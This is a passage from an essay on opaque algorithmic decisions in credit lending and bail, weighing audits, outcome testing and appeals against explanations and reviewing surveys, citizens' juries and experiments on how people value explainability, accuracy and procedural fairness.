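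### Tests, audits and appeals in place of reasons

Abiri suggests that when explanations are too hard to get, institutions could instead publish stable principles that state what a system tries to do and won't do, send short letters of reasons when the consequences are serious, and give people a predictable way to have a decision reviewed. The letters are an odd inclusion because he proposes them for systems whose individual decisions nobody can feasibly explain, yet somebody has to find the reasons before putting them in a letter. The published principles and the reviews don't have this problem, and banks and courts can add tests and audits to them.

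*Outcome testing* means comparing scores with what people later did. For rejected applicants, a bank can do this only by lending to some of them anyway. Suppose it rejects 10,000 applicants a year with an average score of 0.55, then lends to 200 of them chosen at random. If the scores are right, about 110 of the 200 should default. Chance alone could move the observed rate by about 7 percentage points either way, so the bank would notice if the true rate were 30 percent. But perhaps only ten of the 200 had moved home and kept their jobs, as our borrower did. For a group of ten, the margin is about 30 points, which is too wide to show whether the network's scores are right for people like her.

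The bank can run such an experiment because it is risking its own money. A court can hardly release a random selection of the defendants it considers most dangerous. Comparing lenient judges with strict ones, as Kleinberg and colleagues did, is only a partial substitute.

An *independent audit* lets an outsider examine the model and the data. It can reveal discrimination that no single applicant could see, but it mostly measures averages. Suppose a network gets 9,500 of 10,000 decisions right, and its 500 mistakes include refusing all 20 people whose records contain a certain unusual entry. Correcting those 20 decisions would raise its accuracy only from 95 to 95.2 percent, so an auditor who didn't already suspect the entry would probably overlook it. If one of the 20 people received an explanation that mentioned the entry, they might quickly spot the problem.

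Audits also go out of date, whereas a doctor's licence remains informative because the doctor is still the same person a year later. Wood and Rebera (2026) note in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* that developers may retrain a system within weeks or months, before anyone has finished reviewing the old version.

Wood and Rebera, who write mainly about the military, describe a case in which human review succeeds. Security staff use an opaque program to flag possible threats, and it flags an unarmed person. A reviewer looks at the video, sees no weapon, and nothing further happens. The reviewer doesn't need to know why the program was wrong, because the video is separate evidence of whether the person is armed.

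A loan officer who reviews a score of 0.62 may have no independent evidence to check it against. If the form wrongly says that the applicant moved, the officer can ask for a utility bill and correct the record. If the form is accurate but the network has scored it badly, the officer has only the same form and a personal opinion. Wood and Rebera add that involving a person doesn't guarantee that the person can intervene. Reviewers may be unable to understand the system, follow every step or act quickly enough, or they may simply go along with the machine, a tendency that psychologists call *automation bias*. Wood and Rebera also suggest treating judgment as a finite resource, which seems plausible for an employee reviewing the eightieth file of the day.

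The results on judges who depart from an algorithm's recommendation are mixed, and they don't show what someone who appeals would like to know: how often a reviewer who looks again at a wrong score will recognise the error.

A calculation with invented figures shows why it matters who asks for a review. Suppose a bank refuses 1,000 people, 100 of them wrongly, and a reviewer reverses half of the wrong refusals but also a tenth of the right ones:

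| Whom the officer reviews | Wrong refusals reversed | Right refusals reversed | Total mistakes afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| All 1,000 people | 50 | 90 | 140 |
| 100 people who appeal, 60 of them wrongly refused | 30 | 4 | 74 |

If the officer reviews every refusal, the review does more harm than good, because there are so many correct refusals to overturn by mistake. This assumes that a bad loan and a wrong refusal are equally serious, which the borrower might dispute. If the people who appeal are mostly those with a real complaint, the same officer does some good. But applicants can only judge whether to appeal if they have some idea of what went wrong. Someone who gets a refusal without an explanation can't tell whether she is one of the 100, and the people who appeal will tend to be the confident ones with time to spare. Appeals are therefore a poor replacement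 for explanations and work best alongside them.

### Loans and bail compared

How much these arguments prove depends on the kind of decision. Four differences matter most:

| | Our borrower's loan | The defendant's bail |
|---|---|---|
| Did the person choose to enter the process? | Yes, and she may be able to apply elsewhere | No |
| Can a later decision undo the harm? | Often, though she may lose a house or a job by then | No, since nobody can give back time spent in jail |
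| Who holds the power? | Usually a private company | The state |
| Does the person deserve a judgment on their own conduct? | To some extent | Yes, more than in almost any other setting short of a trial |

#### Choice

The borrower asked the bank to assess her, and if she dislikes its methods, she can go to a lender that uses a points table or has a person read the application. This freedom to choose makes an unexplained refusal easier to defend, and it is also why the patient's choice of an opaque program is so unobjectionable. But the borrower loses that freedom if every lender buys its scores from the same company, because all the banks would then rely on the same judgment of her creditworthiness. The defendant doesn't have even a nominal choice, since the police brought him to court and he can't move his case to a county that uses a different score.

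#### Reversing a mistake

A month's delay may be tolerable for someone refinancing a debt but disastrous for someone about to buy a house. It is always serious for a man in jail, because he may lose his job and his home, and an acquittal won't restore them. This difference matters most when audits or other measures are used as substitutes for explanation. If an audit finds a year later that the network misread a certain kind of record, a bank may write to the people affected and offer them loans, but the finding does nothing for defendants who have already served the time.

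#### Public and private power

A private bank can ordinarily refuse to do business with someone, although statutes in the United States and Europe require it to give reasons. A court uses force and acts in the name of the public, including the defendant, so Lazar's demand that power be justified applies most clearly to bail. Müller thinks democratic legitimacy may be a more urgent question when even a system's analysts can't find out the reasons for its decisions, since that kind of opacity is hard to remedy.

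The line between public and private is less clear than the table suggests. Governments also lend money to students, and a court may rely on a program run by a private company. Abiri argues that the public experiences some companies' power as governmental, and that internal rules and appeals can improve how a company uses this power without showing why it should have it. A credit bureau whose score decides who can rent, borrow or get a phone contract is a much better example of such power than a single bank in a competitive market.

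#### Judging someone's own conduct

In a standard example from the philosophy of law, 99 of 100 prisoners in a yard attack a guard, and nobody can tell which one refused to join in. Any given prisoner is 99 percent likely to have taken part, but many philosophers and lawyers think a court may not convict him on that figure alone. The figure is the same for the innocent man as for the other 99, so it gives him no evidence about his own conduct to dispute. If they are right, reliability isn't always enough to justify what an institution does to a person, even when it strongly supports a belief about him.

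A bail decision, unlike a conviction, depends on predicting whether a defendant will come to court. Requiring proof of his future conduct would rule out all prediction, including judges' hunches and the Public Safety Assessment (PSA). A more workable requirement is that the prediction rest mainly on things the defendant has done and can speak to. Two missed court dates would meet this requirement, because he could explain that he was in hospital. His age would not meet it, nor would an unexplained combination of facts that was correlated with missed dates among other people.

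Lenders can make a better case than courts for judging people by what similar people did, because they are risking their own money and insurers have long set prices this way. Even so, the borrower would have more reason to accept a refusal based on missed payments than one based on a recent move, since the payments are part of her own record as a borrower. If the bank can show that its stated reasons are accurate and lets her dispute them, it has met most of her claim without explaining any of the network's hidden units. The same measures would leave the defendant with a real grievance, because he would be in jail while he disputed the reasons and the court could have used a table he could read.

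A court might try to keep the benefits of an opaque network by using it only in people's favour. The network could clear 70 of every 100 defendants for release without a hearing, and a judge would decide about the other 30 without seeing their scores. A bank could automate its approvals in the same way. This avoids most of the objections, because releasing a defendant needs no justification. But the judge would still know from the other 30 defendants' presence in court that the network hadn't cleared them, and neither the judge nor the defendants could find out why.

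## What people accept when asked or tested

Most people might be content with a court that let an opaque network decide whom to release, since few expect to be defendants. Researchers can measure this approval, but it doesn't make the court's decisions legitimate, because a majority can approve of an injustice or reject a fair procedure it has misunderstood.

What people say about AI can also differ from what they do. YouGov's *Britons are concerned about AI* reports that half of Britons use it every week despite their worries about privacy and trust. *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'* (Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues, 2018) mentions a news service whose users wanted reasons for its recommendations but opened no more articles when they got them. But *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger, Luo and colleagues, 2022)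 describes a study in which people avoided a program that recommended jokes when it seemed opaque, even though they knew it outperformed humans. Choosing a joke or a news article has small consequences, and most of the evidence on loans and bail comes from what people say about imaginary cases.

### When an explanation costs accuracy

Nussberger and colleagues ran seven studies with 2,475 people in the United States and Britain. In the first, 170 Americans read about 20 uses of AI and rated from 1 to 5 how important it was for each to be explainable "even if it performs accurately". The median rating was 5 for reviewing parole and 2 for organising pictures. In representative samples of 258 Americans and 246 Britons, the average across the uses was about 3.7. People gave higher ratings when the stakes were high or when the AI was sharing out something scarce. When they rated programs that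 were 60 to 90 percent accurate, they still valued explanations, though slightly less for the more accurate programs.

None of these people had to give anything up for an explanation. In two further studies, with 112 and 1,344 Americans, participants moved a slider between an AI that was "completely accurate" but "not at all explainable" and one that was "completely explainable" but "not at all accurate". On average they favoured accuracy, and they favoured it more strongly when the stakes were high or the resource was scarce, the same conditions in which people most wanted explanations.

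The slider probably exaggerates this preference for accuracy. Nobody has any use for an AI that is not at all accurate, but a bank that chose a points table over a neural network might lose only half a percentage point of accuracy. Nussberger and colleagues also acknowledge that they defined accuracy in terms of mistakes, which may have made it more attractive. The average answer favoured accuracy only slightly. Judging by their published figures, individual answers varied by about four times as much as the average differed from the midpoint, so many must have favoured explanations. In the larger study, the stakes made very little difference.

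Two citizens' juries had longer to think and a more realistic choice. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates data protection in the UK, commissioned them with health researchers in Manchester. They formed part of a project with the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI. In February 2019, 18 people in Manchester and 18 in Coventry spent five days questioning experts, including one who argued for accuracy and one who argued for explanations. ICO's *Project explAIn* (2019) describes the three systems they had to choose between in each of four cases, and van der Veer, Riste and colleagues (2021), in *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*, report the votes:

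| Case | 75% accurate, full explanation | 85% accurate, partial explanation | 95% accurate, no explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing a stroke | 0 | 5 | 31 |
| Matching a kidney to a patient | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Shortlisting people for a job | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Choosing offenders for rehabilitation instead of prosecution | 15 | 13 | 8 |

In the criminal justice case, 28 of the 36 jurors gave up at least ten percentage points of accuracy to get some explanation. They doubted that an AI could judge something as complicated as whether a person would reoffend, and they worried about bias in the records, though some replied that human decisions are biased too. They thought an explanation would help job applicants do better next time, and that there was not necessarily one best person for a job. They thought a kidney patient mainly needs to know that there is a match.

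The "partial explanation" that jurors could choose identified which facts mattered but not how. It was their most popular choice for job applications, and it is close to what Regulation B requires an American lender to tell a rejected applicant. No jury considered a loan, but a rejected borrower, like a rejected job applicant, wants to know what to change. A jury might demand even more explanation for bail, because our defendant is in a worse position than the offenders in the jurors' case, who might get help instead of a prosecution.

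With only 36 jurors, a few votes could change the results. In the job case, the Manchester jury split evenly between the three systems, while 14 of the 18 jurors in Coventry chose the middle one. The evidence also differed between cases. Jurors heard from a kidney patient and a stroke charity support worker in the medical cases, but in the others they heard from people who would use the systems, such as recruitment staff, and not from anyone a system might reject. ICO notes that some experts consider the trade-off artificial, and INSEAD Knowledge reports a large comparison of models that often found no trade-off.

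Van der Veer and colleagues conclude that a law guaranteeing an explanation of every AI decision might go against people's wishes, and that the rules should differ between fields. Their results support this for medicine, but are equally good evidence against a law that let courts and employers withhold explanations whenever that improved accuracy.

### What national surveys ask

Surveys reach far more people but seldom force them to choose. The Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of data and AI, runs the largest recent British survey on this question with the Alan Turing Institute. Modhvadia's *How do people feel about AI?* explains that the survey's two waves used random-probability samples, which represent a population better than volunteer panels do. In the latest wave, 3,513 UK adults answered in October and November 2024, nearly all online.

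NatCen's *How does the public feel about Artificial Intelligence (AI)?* reports that the public put explainability ahead of accuracy. It bases this on the 31 percent who preferred humans to make the decisions and explain them. That was also the most common answer in the first wave, according to the Ada Lovelace Institute and Alan Turing Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* (2023). The answer doesn't specify how many more mistakes humans would make, so people could choose it without having to trade accuracy for explanations. The slider studies offered different answers, so a person could consistently choose this one in the survey and lean towards accuracy on the slider.

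When asked what would make them more comfortable with AI, 65 percent of the survey's respondents chose being able to appeal to a human and 61 percent chose information about how it reaches its decisions. The share of respondents concerned about using AI to assess welfare eligibility rose from 44 percent in the first wave to 59 percent in the second.

Questions that don't mention accuracy tend to produce stronger opposition. In an earlier British survey for the RSA, a charity that promotes social change, 60 percent opposed automated decisions in recruitment and criminal justice. In the United States, according to the law firm Ballard Spahr, the 2026 Consumer Reports publication *AI and Consumer Finance* found that about 75 percent of consumers worry that AI could lead to bias or unfair treatment in financial services, and only 8 percent think current laws protect them adequately. These figures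 are a rough guide because the firm doesn't give the sample or the wording of the questions. They also concern bias and legal protection, and somebody who fears bias might be satisfied by a good audit rather than an explanation.

Much less evidence comes from outside Europe and North America. Ipsos' *The British reserve* reports that in 2026 AI products made 62 percent of Britons nervous and 29 percent excited, compared with averages of 50 and 51 percent across 32 countries. Attitudes in Britain and the other English-speaking countries Ipsos groups with it are therefore a poor guide to the rest of the world. But excitement about products is weak evidence of whether people in Nairobi or Jakarta would accept a loan refusal without reasons.

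### How people take bad news

Tom Tyler, a psychologist who studies why people obey the law, found that people judge an authority by more than whether they win. As Abiri summarises his work, people more readily accept a decision, even one that goes against them, when the authority gives reasons they can understand. Such reasons can show that the authority was neutral, listened to them and treated them with respect. Researchers call such treatment *procedural justice*, and the chance to put one's own side *voice*. Our defendant might resent his detention less if the judge first let him explain that he missed a court date because he was in hospital.

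Lind and colleagues found in 1990 that people judged a decision fairer when they had a say, even if it came too late to change anything. This suggests that people value having a say for more than its help in correcting mistakes.

Binns and colleagues tested whether similar attitudes apply to decisions by algorithms. Their participants read about invented people who had, for example, been refused a loan, been passed over for promotion or had their bank account frozen. Each explanation took one of four forms:

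- an input attribution;
- a counterfactual explanation;
- a similar customer from the past;
- statistics about people of the same age, sex or income.

One of 19 people interviewed thought it fair to refuse a man a loan if the bank also told him that £2,000 more income would have been enough. Another objected to "reducing a human being to a percentage", and a third complained that there was no room for negotiation. *A cold, technical decision-maker* (2020), a study in four countries, similarly reports that people saw automated decisions as less flexible and less compassionate.

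In an online experiment with 325 people, each participant saw only one form of explanation, or none. The kind of decision affected their answers so much that it hid any effect of the explanation. The form of explanation mattered mainly in a second experiment, where 65 people compared all four forms for the same refusal. A real borrower gets one letter and has nothing to compare it with, so on this evidence the bank's choice between an attribution and a counterfactual may hardly affect how fair she thinks the refusal is, even if one would help her much more.

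Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, cite two studies of appeals against loan decisions. In one, Yurrita and colleagues found that people valued both explanations and the ability to contest a decision. In the other, Lyons and colleagues found that rejected loan applicants cared more about the type and speed of a review than about who carried it out.

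Wang and colleagues' own experiment is the most useful for comparing safeguards, though it concerns jobs. They showed 1,919 American job seekers eight pairs of hiring systems and asked which one they would rather have assess them. A computer set each system's properties at random, so the effect of each property on people's choices could be separated from the others:

| Change to the hiring system | Change in the chance that people choose it |
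|---|---|
| AI suggests and a human decides, instead of AI alone | +28.7 points |
| Wrongful rejections fall from 30% to 10% | +28.5 points |
| AI screens first and a human decides, instead of AI alone | +25.7 points |
| A human reviews rejections on request | +15.6 points |
| Applicants can ask for a human from the start | +12.9 points |
| Applicants get a "meaningful explanation" | +12.8 points |
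| An independent body audits for bias | +6.8 points |

The 15.6-point figure means people chose systems with a review in roughly 58 percent of comparisons and systems without one in roughly 42 percent. An explanation affected people's choices slightly less than a review did, and less than half as much as having a human make the decision.

As wrongful rejections rose from 10 to 30 percent, the value people placed on a review changed by less than three points in either direction, and the value of an explanation showed the same pattern. If people wanted a review only because it corrects mistakes, they should have valued it more when the system made more of them. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that people value procedure partly for its own sake, as Tyler's work would suggest.

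Another possibility is that the job seekers, who were comparing six properties at once, may have missed that a qualified applicant is three times as likely to need the review when the system wrongly rejects 30 percent instead of 10. The descriptions did not tell them how often a review would succeed. They were also choosing before anyone had rejected them, whereas Tyler's finding is about how people react afterwards.

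### Better judgment or only more trust

*A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) reviews research in which explanations made automated decisions seem fairer and narrowed the gap with human decisions. A bank could respond to this finding by explaining its refusals honestly or by simply trying to soothe applicants. Binns and colleagues did not examine whether explanations accurately described the model, and they mention the concern that explanations might be only comforting stories.

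Even an empty reason can persuade people. In a 1978 experiment, Langer and colleagues asked people at a copying machine to let someone go first. When the favour was small, 60 percent agreed without being given a reason, 93 percent agreed when the reason was "because I have to make copies", which explains nothing, and 94 percent agreed when the reason was a real one, being in a rush. When the favour was larger, the empty reason had no effect, but the real one still helped. People may therefore examine the reasons for a refused mortgage more carefully than the reasons for a small favour.

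Explanations can also mislead the people who use a system. In a study by Bansal and colleagues (2021), people who answered questions with advice from an AI were more likely to accept the advice when it came with an explanation, whether or not it was right. The advice improved their answers, but explanations did not improve them further. In experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021), people who estimated the prices of flats were worse at correcting a model's large mistakes when they could see how it worked, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

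A rise in accuracy is not enough to show that explanations have improved anyone's judgment. Suppose a program advises a loan officer on 100 applications and is right about 80 of them:

| | Follows right advice (of 80) | Follows wrong advice (of 20) | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanations | 60 | 10 | 70 |
| Explanations that only increase trust | 72 | 18 | 74 |
| Explanations that improve judgment | 72 | 6 | 86 |

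In the middle row of these invented figures, the officer makes four more correct decisions but catches only two of the program's mistakes instead of ten. An officer who always followed the program would make even more correct decisions, 80 in all. A bank that wants its staff to catch errors has to test whether explanations help them reject *wrong* advice. The danger for the borrower is that she believes a false reason and doesn't appeal.

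Binns and colleagues cite research in which explanations reduced trust because people thought the explanations lacked detail. One juror in the British study feared that doctors would be most likely to follow a program's wrong advice if it gave no explanation. The effect of an explanation probably depends largely on whether people have the time and knowledge to check the reasons it gives. A loan officer with only the application form may be less able to do this than a doctor with a scan.

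### Approval and consent

People can't consent to something they don't know about. In the latest British survey, only 24 percent had heard of AI being used to assess loan applications. In the RSA's earlier survey, only 9 percent knew about automated decisions in criminal justice. Most respondents were therefore reacting to a practice they had just learned about from the questionnaire, and their earlier silence can't count as agreement.

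Deltapoll surveyed 2,055 UK adults in June 2026 for Responsible AI UK (2026) and King's College London. King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use* (2026) reports that 42 percent deliberately limit how much AI they use. It also quotes Kate Devlin, a professor there, who argues that real consent includes being able to opt out. A defendant can't decline a court's risk score as easily as someone who distrusts a chatbot can close it.

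Survey averages, like averages in audits, can also hide the people with the most to lose. If a network wrongly refuses loans to an unusual group that makes up 2 percent of the population, a representative survey of 1,000 people will include about 20 of its members. Even if all 20 object, overall approval could still be 98 percent.
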